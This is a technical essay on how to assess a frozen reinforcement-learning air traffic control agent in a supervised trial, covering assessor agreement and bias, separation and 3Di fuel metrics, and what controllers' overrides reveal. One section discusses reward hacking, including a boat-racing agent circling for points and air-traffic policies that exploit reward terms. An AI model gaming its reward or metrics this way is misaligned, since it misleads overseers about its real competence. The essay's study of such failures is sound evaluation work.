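A reinforcement-learning agent may be especially prone to this. Developers who read that the agent turned an aircraft too late for crossing traffic might add many similar crossings to its training, and the retrained policy could get worse in situations that no report mentioned. The policy is frozen during the trial, so retraining could happen only between versions, but engineers could still tune the surrounding software to an exercise they had learned about.

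A review should use each exercise only once to judge competence. After the developers have read the report, they can add the exercise to their practice collection. A few old exercises are worth repeating to catch accidental changes. A frozen policy that receives the same inputs and random seed should make the same recommendations. If it does not, something in the software around it has changed.

### How closely assessors agree

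One assessor's grade is weak evidence if another would have given a different one. Carvell and colleagues measured how closely assessors agreed on 19 half-hour runs in BluebirdDT, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently. Agreement between their grades was 0.59 by mean Spearman's rho and 0.64 by Kendall's W.

Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the runs. It is 1 if they put them in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group, from 0 to 1. With m instructors and no tied ranks, the mean rho across all pairs equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so seven instructors with a W of 0.64 have a mean rho of 0.58.

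To test whether the agreement was due to chance, the team repeatedly shuffled the instructors' scores and recalculated both statistics. The real values were well above the shuffled ones. Instructors also graded agents about as consistently as they graded human trainees, so they share a standard that they can apply to machines. Still, 0.59 is only moderate agreement, so a monthly review with a single assessor per session would depend a good deal on that assessor's personal judgement.

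Averaging several assessors' grades helps because some of their individual errors cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If one assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.59, the average of three assessors' scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.59)/(1 + 2 × 0.59), or about 0.81. With two assessors it is 0.74 and with five it is 0.88, so each extra assessor adds less. If three assessors each watched twelve half-hour sessions a month, this would take 18 hours of their time in total, not counting the reports.

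The calculation treats the mean rank correlation as the reliability of one rater, and assumes that all raters are equally reliable and make independent errors. Independence is doubtful for raters who trained at the same college, because they may make the same mistakes, and averaging cannot remove mistakes they all share.

A further assumption, probably the weakest, is that the sessions in a review differ in quality as much as the 19 runs did. The study mixed trainees with agents, whereas a review would grade one frozen agent repeatedly, so the differences between sessions would probably be smaller and harder to see. If the standard deviation of true quality halved while the raters' errors stayed the same, the reliability of one rater would fall from 0.59 to about 0.26, and that of three raters would be only 0.52. A review might then detect a serious decline, but it could not reliably show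 that the agent was slightly worse in May than in April.

Older American work also suggests that trained observers can grade controllers consistently on most points. In *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form*, Sollenberger, Stein and Gromelski (1997) trained six supervisors and training specialists, who then watched 20 one-hour videotapes of controllers in a simulation and graded each controller on 24 scales. Most of the scales were reasonably reliable. A review should therefore check agreement separately for each competency, since a good overall figure could hide one that assessors interpret differently.

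### Where assessors can go wrong together

High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. If all seven instructors had marked every agent one grade too low, they would have agreed just as well.

An assessor's opinion of an agent builds up over time. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon, and one described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent that kept failing to plan early. Some of that is learning from experience, but an assessor who has seen three late plans may also judge a fourth plan late when it was fine.

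Familiarity could make assessors lenient too. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed two UK operations rooms and found that controllers take more shortcuts with a colleague whose style they know well and work more formally with someone newly qualified. A controller who had supervised the agent for months might likewise compensate for its habits without noticing, and then overlook them when grading it. A review panel should include assessors who have never worked with the agent.

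Assessors may also judge advice differently because a machine produced it. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* describes an experiment in which controllers saw replays of their own earlier solutions to conflicts and rejected 61 of them, or 23.8%. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* explains that the controllers believed the solutions came from automation. The rejections suggest a prejudice against machines but don't prove it, because the controllers may have changed their minds about the best solution or may dislike advice from anyone.

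To keep assessors from being biased by knowing they are judging the agent, the trial could mix in recordings of human controllers and hide who did the controlling. Assessors would see every clearance in the same format. Carvell and colleagues mixed human and agent runs in their reliability study, but they do not say whether the instructors knew which were which. In medicine, where hiding the treatment from assessors is common practice, reviews of trials have found that assessors who know which patients received the treatment tend to report larger benefits.

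Masking whether a human or the agent was in control may be difficult because agents can have a recognisable style. After grading each run, assessors should guess which it was. If their guesses are right much more often than chance, the masking has failed.

Assessors can become stricter or more lenient over months without realising it. For example, those who see the same slightly late turn every week may stop recording it. This drift is especially confusing in a trial with a frozen policy, because the agent seems to improve or decline when only the grading has changed.

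The review team can detect drift in assessors' standards by mixing old recordings in with new ones. If an assessor grades a session "Mostly Achieved" in March and the same session "Fully Achieved" in October, the assessor has probably become more lenient, and any improvement over those months is suspect. Examination boards run a related check by giving markers scripts that a senior examiner has already marked. *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form* (1998), an en route version of the American study, measured whether nine raters agreed with their own earlier grades as well as with each other's.

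If the whole panel's standards drift together, its members will still agree with each other, so their agreement won't reveal the drift. Airlines face the same problem in checking pilots. In *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, Xie distinguishes agreement among evaluators from agreement with a reference standard and treats both as necessary for airlines. For the trial, a group of senior assessors could agree on grades for a set of recordings before the first review. Every assessor would then grade some of these recordings each month without knowing which ones had agreed grades.

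People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. For example, anaesthetists reviewing the same case are less likely to call the care appropriate if they hear that the patient suffered permanent harm. In a supervised trial, hindsight would mostly favour the agent, because the controller corrects bad advice and nearly every session ends well. It would work against the agent in the few sessions that assessors review after an incident.

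To reduce hindsight bias, the review team can pause the replay when a recommendation appears and have the assessor write down a judgement before seeing what followed. The assessor can add comments later but can't change the original entry. This takes longer than watching straight through, so the team might do it only for a random selection of recommendations.

An agent may control traffic safely but in a way that no instructor would teach. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones, which Carvell and colleagues say made its solutions less like the technique the college teaches. Hawk's rules came partly from interviews with experts, so assessors recognise what it is doing, and they gave it higher marks than Falcon for controlling.

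This preference is partly justified. The supervising controller has to anticipate what the agent will do and may have to take over from it, and both are easier when the agent uses familiar techniques. Even so, unfamiliar or clumsy controlling is a different fault from unsafe controlling. Procter and colleagues report that Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. The controllers thought Hawk was much too cautious, which is a fair criticism of its efficiency but not of its safety.

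An assessor who marks safety down should have to say what would cause a loss of separation, such as a slow pilot, a stronger wind or the absence of any further clearance. Someone else can then run those cases in the digital twin. If the aircraft stay apart in all of them, the complaint probably belongs under controlling rather than safety.

The agent may do something sensible for a reason that will fail elsewhere. For example, the published avoidance policy cannot take altitude into account. An assessor who saw it turn two aircraft apart when both were at 30,000 feet would have no complaint. If one of them were at 34,000 feet, no turn would be necessary, but the policy would still turn them apart because its inputs would be the same.

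Assessors can look for this with pairs of runs that differ in one respect. If they move the conflicting aircraft to a safe level, the recommendation to turn should disappear. If they instead add a distant aircraft flying in the opposite direction, the recommendation should stay the same. The case study suggests a related explanation, in which software generates a statement of what the agent would have recommended if another aircraft had been five nautical miles further away. Assessors should test such statements by moving the aircraft in the twin.

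Assessors can also identify a fault correctly but misjudge its cause. For example, one agent failed MBT after the team had limited how far ahead it could plan. Richard Cannon told CANSO that the team traced the problem to processing power by using analytical results alongside the assessment. With only the assessors' reports, developers might have rewritten planning logic that worked. In a live trial, assessors should record what the agent did and why it was a problem, and engineers should use the logs to find the cause.

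## Continuous metrics of safety, efficiency and procedure

In twelve half-hour sessions a month, the assessors see six hours of traffic, which is little more than 1% of the trial sector's open hours if it is open for sixteen hours a day. A continuous metric is a number that software computes from all the traffic or all the recommendations, so it also covers the hours when no assessor is watching.

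Pepper and colleagues describe three families of metrics that BluebirdDT already computes in simulation: safety (losses of separation and "assured-safety indicators"), efficiency (fuel consumption and the UK's 3D Inefficiency Score) and procedure (whether aircraft meet their coordination conditions, and how many clearances the agent issues). In a live trial, the same calculations could run on real tracks and on NATS's time-stamped records of clearances and coordinations. Most of the results would be hard to interpret without knowing what human controllers achieved in the same sector with similar traffic. The trial team could work that out from the twin's archive of more than 20 million flights, which goes back to 2016.

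### Losses of separation and the closest approach

To count losses of separation, software checks every pair of aircraft at each radar update to see whether they are inside both the horizontal and vertical separation limits. If a pair stays inside both limits for several updates in a row, the software counts one event. Dividing the total by flight hours makes busy and quiet months comparable.

Updates come about six seconds apart, and two jets flying toward each other at a combined 900 knots get 1.5 nautical miles closer in that time. If they pass 4.95 miles apart, they are inside the lateral limit for less than six seconds, so the whole breach can fall between two updates. Software therefore has to calculate how close the aircraft came between updates.

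The same calculation, run forward, predicts how close they will come. Let r be the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v its relative velocity, both in the horizontal plane. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, the squared distance between them after time t is |r + vt|², or r·r + 2t(r·v) + t²(v·v). Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of closest approach:

t* = −(r·v)/(v·v)

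The distance at that time is |r + v t*|.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same level, with a relative position of (30, 4) nautical miles and a relative velocity of (−480, 0) knots. Then r·v is −14,400 and v·v is 230,400, so t* is 0.0625 hours, or 3.75 minutes. At that time the relative position is (0, 4), so the aircraft pass 4 miles apart. They come within 5 miles of each other after about 3 minutes 22 seconds, which is how long the controller has to prevent a loss of separation.

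A negative t* means the aircraft are already moving apart, so the present distance is the smallest. If their velocities are identical, the distance never changes and the formula does not apply. If either aircraft is climbing or descending, software must also compare their levels throughout the time they are within 5 miles of each other, because they may lose vertical separation before or after the closest approach.

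The number of losses of separation is a poor measure of competence, as Hawk and Falcon showed in MBT, because losses are rare and depend partly on luck. A controller who acts late twenty times may still avoid a loss every time.

### Why a predicted six miles may not be enough

Suppose the agent recommends a heading, and the formula gives a closest approach of 6 miles. This looks safe, with a mile to spare, but the prediction assumes both aircraft will fly exactly as expected.

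Wind can use up the spare mile when one aircraft is flying a heading and the other is following its planned route. The autopilot of the aircraft on the route corrects for the wind, so only the aircraft on the heading drifts. If both were flying headings in the same wind, they would drift together and the distance between them would change little. Suppose the sideways distance in the earlier example is 6 miles instead of 4, and the crosswind pushing the aircraft towards the other is 20 knots stronger than forecast. The aircraft drifts about 1.25 miles in 3.75 minutes, so they pass 4.75 miles apart.

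A pilot who is slow to turn has a similar effect. If the turn moves the aircraft sideways at 120 knots, each 30 seconds of delay reduces that sideways movement by one nautical mile.

The formula also extends both tracks in straight lines, but the other aircraft may be due to turn at a waypoint in two minutes, towards the aircraft that the agent has just moved out of its way. The new heading may also keep the two aircraft 6 miles apart but lead into the path of a third. A controller could correct any of these problems with another clearance, but separation is ensured only if no further clearance is needed.

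The formula can also raise a false alarm. If an aircraft is climbing towards another's level but is cleared only to 1,000 feet below it, separation is ensured, yet software that simply extends the climb would predict a loss of separation. To avoid this, the software needs the cleared level from NATS's records and, where available, the level the pilot has selected on board.

### Measuring ensured separation

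Pepper and colleagues do not define their assured-safety indicators. One way to build one is to copy the current traffic into the twin, issue no further clearances and run the twin forward many times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays. If 12 of 200 runs ended in a loss of separation, the indicator for that moment would be 6%.

This takes a lot of computing. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so 200 runs of ten minutes each would take 40 minutes one after another. The trial team would need many machines, or would have to check only when the agent recommends something or the traffic changes.

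The answer also depends on how well the twin predicts aircraft movements. Pepper and colleagues tested the twin's most likely predictions on a week of real descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in the airspace. The mean absolute error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Even that smaller error, if it lasted two minutes, would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted level. The indicator therefore has to use a realistic range of descent rates, or it will accept plans that depend on two aircraft passing through each other's levels at just the right moment.

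Even a good indicator covers only the uncertainties its designers include. If they vary the pilot's delay between 5 and 20 seconds, a plan that would fail with a 40-second delay can still get a perfect score.

The team could test the indicator against assessors' notes before relying on it. If it flagged only two of Hawk's six failures to ensure separation, it would not be measuring what assessors mean by safety, even if its formula were sensible.

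### Conflict alerts and the severity of incidents

Short-term conflict alert (STCA), an automatic warning that control centres already have, could serve as an early indicator. It uses radar tracks to predict whether two aircraft will lose separation, typically within about two minutes, and warns the controller. Alerts are more common than losses of separation, so they give the monitoring team more events to study. They also come from software that is independent of the agent.

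Many alerts are false, however. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 conflict alerts from American en route centres and classified 45% as false, with the proportion ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. They found that controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. A simple tally of alerts would count these cases as failures, so the monitoring team should check whether a clearance that solved the problem had already been issued.

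The team should also record when the alert system was working, because a low alert count is not evidence of safety if the system was off. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the visual conflict alert at the controller's workstation was out of service for maintenance.

Severity scoring distinguishes minor losses of separation from dangerous ones. European investigators use a method from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, based on how close the aircraft came, how fast they were closing and how well the controller was managing the situation. Two aircraft that pass 4.8 miles apart while the controller is already turning them away get a much lower score than two that pass 2 miles apart because nobody noticed them. Part of the score depends on judgement, so the concerns about agreement between assessors apply too.

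There is only weak evidence that either measure predicts the most serious events. Collisions between airliners under air traffic control are too rare to test the prediction statistically. Researchers can compare alerts with losses of separation instead, but the same comparison is partly circular for severity scores, because the distance between the aircraft is used to calculate them. A rise in alerts or average severity is a good reason to investigate, but a low figure is only weak evidence that the agent is competent.

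### Fuel and the 3D Inefficiency Score

Controllers also have to get aircraft to their destinations without wasting fuel. Air traffic systems do not normally receive fuel readings from aircraft, so software estimates consumption from each aircraft's type, speed, level, rate of climb and assumed weight.

Fuel burned per minute can mislead because a flight with a lower rate may take longer and use more fuel in total. An aircraft that burns 40 kilograms a minute for 20 minutes uses 800 kilograms, while one that burns 42 for 18 minutes uses 756. The total for a single sector can also mislead, because climbing takes more fuel per minute than level flight. An agent could improve its sector's figures by keeping aircraft low and leaving the climb to the next sector, even though the whole flight would burn more.

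The 3D Inefficiency Score, or 3Di, is a simpler proxy for wasted fuel that covers the whole flight. NATS scores nearly every commercial flight in UK airspace from its radar track (Molloy, 2016, *How NATS Manages Airspace Efficiency*). A score of zero means no inefficiency, and a very inefficient flight can score over 100. As of 2016, NATS received a bonus or penalty of up to 1% of revenue, depending on its annual average score.

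In the formula that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) set out in 2015, the score is a weighted sum:

3Di = β₁H + β₂V(climb) + β₃V(cruise) + β₄V(descent)

H measures the extra distance flown, and each V measures level flight below the requested cruising level in that phase. Analysts estimated how much more fuel each of 145,865 flights from 2013 burned than it would have on an ideal path, and chose the weights β so that the combination of H and V best matched the difference. They tested the result on another 72,935 flights.

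McEnteggart and Whidborne (2015), in *A Trajectory Optimization Based Analysis of the 3Di Flight Efficiency Metric*, give the ingredients in detail for an earlier version, which had extra terms. H is (D − G)/G, where D is the distance flown and G is the shortest distance between the same two points. A flight that covers 330 miles when 300 would have been enough has an H of 0.1. Each stretch of level flight adds

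t(L − l)/(TL)

to V, where t is its duration, l its level, L the requested level and T the duration of the flight. Suppose an aircraft on a one-hour flight asks for 36,000 feet and spends 12 minutes level at 30,000. This adds 12 × 6,000/(60 × 36,000), or about 0.03. At 18,000 feet the same 12 minutes would add 0.1. Time spent above the requested level adds nothing, and *Understanding how the 3Di score works* (2021) confirms that it does not improve the score either.

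No real flight scores zero. In 2010, NATS, British Airways and two airports planned every stage of a flight from Heathrow to Edinburgh to use as little fuel as possible, but the flight still scored 1.4 because of the noise-reducing departure route and the turns before landing.

According to its *KEA working note*, the CAA considers 3Di better suited to UK airspace than KEA, a European measure of horizontal distance alone. But 3Di was not designed to judge a single controller or agent. Molloy reports that 80% of the inefficiency in UK airspace in 2015 arose within 40 nautical miles of an airport, where an agent in a high en route sector has little influence. It helps that NATS can calculate the score for a single sector or shift, but weather and traffic still affect it. NATS's *Airspace efficiency* gives monthly scores of 27.52, 28.86 and 29.37 for April to June 2023. If the trial had begun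 that May, the agent might have been blamed for the month's higher score, which NATS attributes to busier skies, more holding near airports and the direction in which runways were operating.

McEnteggart and Whidborne also found a case in which the 3Di score ranks flights in the wrong order. They simulated three ways for an Airbus A321 to climb to 22,000 feet and reach the same distance from take-off. The most economical climb used 1,265 kilograms of fuel, but 3Di would have given it the worst score because it flew level for a while near the ground to gain speed. The other two used 1,376 and 1,458 kilograms and would both have scored a perfect zero. They acknowledge that the most economical climb was not very practical, but it shows that level flight does not always waste fuel.

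A more serious problem for the agent is that safe controlling can worsen its 3Di score. NATS teaches controllers to stop a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, and the level flight that follows adds to 3Di. An agent that did not use this technique would look more efficient. If 3Di improves during the trial, the monitoring team should check that the indicator of ensured separation has not got worse.

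### Coordination and the number of clearances

The main procedural metric is the share of aircraft that leave the sector at the agreed place and level. Software compares each aircraft's track at the boundary with the agreement in force at the time. The software needs the full history of the agreement, because if the next sector asks for a lower level and the record keeps only the original one, an aircraft that correctly leaves at the lower level will count as a failure.

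A simple percentage counts all misses equally, so the trial should record the size of each miss as well. The percentage also leaves out how an aircraft reached the agreed level. It might have done so only because its climb was perfectly timed.

The other procedural metric is the number of clearances per aircraft. Each clearance takes radio time and adds to the pilot's and controller's workload. Software can easily count clearances from the log, but a low count is not always good, because an agent that does nothing about a developing conflict also issues very few until the last minute. The count is most useful alongside the number of reversals, such as a left turn soon after a right turn, which usually mean that the first instruction was wrong or not part of a plan.

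### Separating the agent's work from the controller's

In simulation, the agent's instructions go straight to the aircraft, so the outcome reflects the agent's decisions. The attribution problem arises in the hypothetical trial that *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes, because a good outcome there may be due to the agent, the supervising controller or both.

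Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 50 are unsafe, and the controller stops 49 of those, so one affects the traffic. The next month, the agent again makes 50 unsafe recommendations, but the controller is tired or more trusting and stops only 45. Five now affect the traffic instead of one, even though the agent hasn't changed. In the third month, an updated agent makes only 10 unsafe recommendations, but the controller has come to rely on it and stops only five. The same number affect the traffic as in the second month, although the agent is much better.

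Outcomes still matter because passengers experience them and because they measure how well the controller and agent work together. Judging the agent itself requires a separate set of metrics calculated from its recommendations.

| | Metric on outcomes | Metric on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Losses of separation and conflict alerts per 1,000 flight hours | Share of recommendations that would leave separation not ensured |
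| Efficiency | 3Di and estimated fuel for flights through the sector | Predicted extra distance and level flight if the controller follows the advice |
| Coordination | Share of aircraft that leave at the agreed place and level | Share of recommendations consistent with the agreement in force |
| Workload | Clearances per aircraft | Recommendations per aircraft, including revisions and reversals |

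Software should score each recommendation before the controller responds. It would copy the traffic into the twin, issue the recommended clearance there and calculate the indicator of ensured separation. It should also score the traffic with no new clearance, to show how the recommendation changes the risk. A 5% risk with the recommendation is an improvement if the risk without it is 30%, but means the agent has created a problem if the risk without it is 0%.

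The two columns can differ for harmless reasons. An agent may change its advice six times in a minute before the controller issues one clearance. The outcome looks tidy because the pilot hears only one instruction, but the controller has had to read all six changes. A recommendation can also look poor by itself but make sense as the first step of a sequence, such as a turn that makes room for a climb. An assessor would have to review some of these cases by hand.

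Scoring only the agent's recommendations would miss cases where it should have made one and did not. Software can find some of these cases by looking for moments when the predicted risk is rising and the agent has recommended nothing. Others will not show up because the controller resolves the conflict before the agent has to respond.

Even the metrics on recommendations depend partly on the controller, because every clearance the controller issues changes the traffic that the agent receives next. The same agent may score better with a controller who keeps the sector orderly, because its problems are easier. The team could compare scores across controllers and shifts, or test the agent on identical traffic in the twin. Controllers' responses to the advice are another source of evidence and need separate treatment.

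Like replays, the metrics need position data from a source the agent doesn't use. Otherwise, a frozen radar feed will make unsafe advice look good. The team can recalculate the day's metrics later from corrected tracks, but that is too late to give a warning during the shift.

### When the metric resembles the training reward

Developers train a reinforcement-learning agent to earn a high reward. If the trial measures nearly the same thing as that reward, a good result mainly shows that the training worked.

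The published Bluebird policies are rewarded for separation, for infrequent instructions and for leaving at the right level, all of which correspond closely to the safety and procedural metrics. The overlap is smaller for efficiency, because the reward favours staying near the centreline of the planned route, whereas 3Di favours the shortest path. A more direct route could therefore improve the 3Di score but lower the reward.

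The reward for climbing and descending shows how a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to assess. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues define it as exp(−|Δ|/40) − 1, where Δ is the gap, in flight levels, between the level selected for the aircraft and its exit level. A gap of 100 flight levels, or 10,000 feet, gives a penalty of 0.92 per step. The penalty drops to zero as soon as the agent clears the aircraft to its exit level, even though the aircraft may be ten minutes from reaching it. This did no harm in their test, which had a single aircraft and a separate bonus for leaving at the right level. In traffic, the same term would encourage the agent to clear every aircraft straight to its exit level, when an assessor might want a safe intermediate level first, and a metric based on the selected level would score that behaviour as excellent.

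*Reward hacking* is when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from flaws in the training environment, such as a bug that lets an agent skip the task, and notes that the two overlap. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, despite crashing, catching fire and going the wrong way round.

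The cases from air traffic research are milder. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) reports that an earlier reward produced safe separation but did not penalise speed changes, so the new version penalises each one. Likewise, the Bluebird policy that zigzagged along the centreline would have scored very well if distance from the route had been the only metric.

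The penalty on frequent instructions stopped the zigzagging, but it also led the policy to send instructions in bursts. If the penalty starts at −1 and fades over ten steps, a single instruction incurs a total penalty of 5.5. Seven instructions spaced a minute apart incur 38.5, but seven in consecutive steps incur only 11.5, because each new instruction cuts short the previous penalty. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues intended this behaviour, since their wrapper merges each burst into one clearance. Without the wrapper, a pilot would receive seven orders to turn in about 40 seconds, even though the policy was scoring well on its reward for infrequent instructions.

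Such scores can overstate a policy's quality when developers use them to select it. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally across possible policies. If developers choose a policy because it scores 2 points above average, its expected true quality is only 1 point above average, and the other point is favourable error. Training is a much more powerful search than choosing from a list, so error may account for more of a trained policy's lead over the average.

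A poor score on a metric that resembles the reward is much stronger evidence than a good one. If an agent trained to keep aircraft apart starts recommending headings that bring them together, something is wrong. The policy is frozen, so it cannot find new ways to exploit the metric during the trial. Such metrics are therefore useful for detecting changes in traffic, data or software, even though they are weak evidence that the agent is competent.

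### Metrics that the developers do not see

One response is to withhold some metrics from the developers, as MBT does with its test exercises. The regulator or an independent assessor would choose them before the trial and calculate them from the logs. For example, they might measure how often the next sector has to change an aircraft's level within two minutes of receiving it, or how much the predicted risk rises if every pilot responds 30 seconds late. Both figures give some indication of how well the agent controls traffic, and neither is part of the published reward.

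A withheld metric that closely follows the reward, such as the closest approach with a limit of 6 miles instead of 5, would add very little. Developers can also guess many withheld metrics because they know what controllers value. Like a reused traffic exercise, a metric becomes a weaker test once developers have seen the results and revised the agent, and good new metrics are harder to invent than new exercises.

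Withholding a metric also hinders developers, who cannot fix a fault if they hear only that the agent did badly on an undisclosed measure. The assessors could give them the times and aircraft involved in the worst cases without revealing the formula, or publish the metric once the version under test has left service.

Another approach is to test the measures before the trial. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues on the Bluebird team plan to turn assessors' feedback into numerical measures, train agents on them and ask experts to judge how those agents behave. If an agent scores well while controlling traffic badly, the measure is faulty and the team can correct it. Pepper and colleagues likewise say that the twin's objectives for reinforcement learning include "robustness to exploitation". Expert review should remove the more obvious loopholes, but it will not find one that appears only in traffic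 the experts never watched. The team still regards human assessment as necessary because metrics cannot fully capture whether a decision was appropriate.

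## What the controller's acceptances and overrides reveal

In the hypothetical trial, the supervising controller judges each recommendation with the live traffic in view. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* has the system record every response, so the evidence would build up quickly. However, the share of recommendations that controllers override can understate the agent's competence. In one simulation, controllers rejected a third of the advice they received, although all of it would have worked.

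### Recording a response and its reason

Each log entry needs the proposed clearance, the time it appeared, the controller's response and whatever clearance the controller finally issued. There are five possible responses:

- **Accepted:** the controller issues the clearance as proposed.
- **Modified:** the controller issues a changed version, such as a turn of 20 degrees instead of 30.
- **Overridden:** the controller rejects it and does something else, or nothing.
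- **Ignored:** the controller gives no response before the recommendation expires or the agent replaces it.
- **Too late to use:** the controller has already dealt with the problem, or the clearance can no longer solve it.

The label "modified" covers both small changes to the agent's advice and outright replacements of it. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used a finer scale for heading advice. A "nudge" alters the heading slightly, an "adjust" reverses the direction of the turn, and a "change" replaces the turn with a new flight level. A controller who nudges a 30-degree turn to 25 degrees mostly agrees with the agent, but one who turns the aircraft left instead of right does not.

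An acceptance may also be a coincidence. If the controller had already decided on a right turn when the agent proposed the same one, the log records an acceptance even though the advice changed nothing. The log misses an acceptance when the controller speaks the recommended clearance without pressing the accept button. Software can catch these missed acceptances by comparing recommendations logged as ignored with the clearances issued over the next minute or so.

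Controllers should also record why they override the agent. A short list of codes might include "unsafe", "workable but not my choice", "wrong data", "too busy to consider it", and "no confidence in the agent here". Another code should cover information the agent lacked, such as a pilot's request to avoid turbulence. Choosing a code takes attention away from the traffic, so controllers could do it at the end of the session, with a short replay as a reminder. They may have forgotten the real reason by then, or may choose "unsafe" because it sounds more professional than "too busy", so someone else should independently code a sample of the overrides.

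### What one override rate can hide

An override rate of 20% could have several causes, and all of them could occur in the same month. If the advice is poor, different controllers will tend to reject the same kind of recommendation, such as late turns for crossing traffic. If controllers prefer other, equally safe solutions, the rejections will vary from one controller to the next. Controllers may also leave many recommendations unanswered when their workload is high. A controller who distrusts the agent may reject good and bad advice alike, often within a second or two.

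A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides drop from 20% to 8% in three months, the agent's policy has not improved, because it is frozen. Its advice may still be better because engineers have corrected the surrounding software or because traffic has become easier. Controllers may also have learned that a style they disliked is safe, or they may have stopped checking the advice.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

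The experiment in which controllers rejected some of their own earlier solutions separates some of these causes. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the details. Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst asked whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving a conflict, a match they call strategic conformance. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, including three trainees and one tower controller.

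In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios, and the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. In the fourth week, the controllers saw the same conflicts, rotated and given new place names so that nobody would recognise them. This time an advisory appeared that seemed to come from an automated system, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the 512 advisories were based on the controller's own earlier solutions, and half on those of a colleague who had solved the conflict differently.

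Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They rejected their own solutions 64 times according to the thesis, or 61 according to TU Delft's project page. Overall they rejected 34% of the advice, and none of those rejections was necessary to keep the aircraft apart.

A live trial might produce a lower rate. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for a better one.

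The controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. If so, a higher workload can lower the override rate because controllers check less, though it could also raise the rate if they have no time to consider the advice at all. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which may explain part of the difference.

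Response times are ambiguous too. On average, controllers took 4.7 seconds to accept an advisory and 6.9 to reject one. They also responded faster to their own solutions than to a colleague's. A controller who accepts a recommendation in two seconds may have stopped checking, or may already have had the same idea.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked at why controllers reject their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one of four definitions, such as always steering one aircraft behind the other, but only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. A controller may therefore override a turn that they would have chosen themselves at another time.

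The trainees later accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference too small to mean much. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, an override rate of 5%, compared with 34% at Shannon for much the same kind of advice. But some of the experienced group said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one explained that there was "no reason to distrust" it. Five people are too few to explain the gap with Shannon, but it shows that an override rate means little unless we know how the controllers approached the task.

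A larger experiment included advice from machine learning. Westin and colleagues, who devised the scale of nudges and changes, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they supervised a simulated agent whose advice followed their own habits, those of the group, or a reinforcement-learning model that used no data from controllers. (There was too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns in that person's solutions.)

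Acceptance again depended on how closely the advice matched the controller's preferences. For the reinforcement-learning advice, the target separation was particularly important, and controllers responded better when it was close to their preferred margin. An override might therefore mean only that the controller wanted seven miles between two aircraft and the agent offered six. The trial's log should include the predicted closest approach for both the agent's clearance and the controller's, so that reviewers can recognise such cases.

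### When controllers stop checking

None of these experiments was designed to give controllers dangerous advice, so they don't show whether controllers would have caught it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of one's own checks. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers supervise an automatic engine monitor while flying a simulated aircraft. The volunteers noticed about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Controllers may therefore stop checking a frozen agent that gives good advice day after day.

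Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar effect among en route controllers in 2005. The controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict by hand than when using an imperfect automated aid that missed it.

People also follow bad advice from current AI tools. In a 2025 experiment by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice, even though all 44 had training in using AI. Controllers work under different pressures, and no equivalent study of controllers and a reinforcement-learning agent seems to have been published.

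In a trial, the clearest sign that a controller has stopped being vigilant would be that they accept dangerous advice. But if one recommendation in 500 is dangerous and a controller sees 50 per shift, they will see a dangerous one only about once every ten shifts, so their vigilance could fade long before the log contains an example of them accepting one.

### The outcome nobody sees

When a controller overrides a recommendation, the aircraft follows the controller's clearance, so nobody learns what would have happened under the recommendation. Courts face the same problem in evaluating bail decisions, because they never learn whether a defendant kept in jail would have offended if released.

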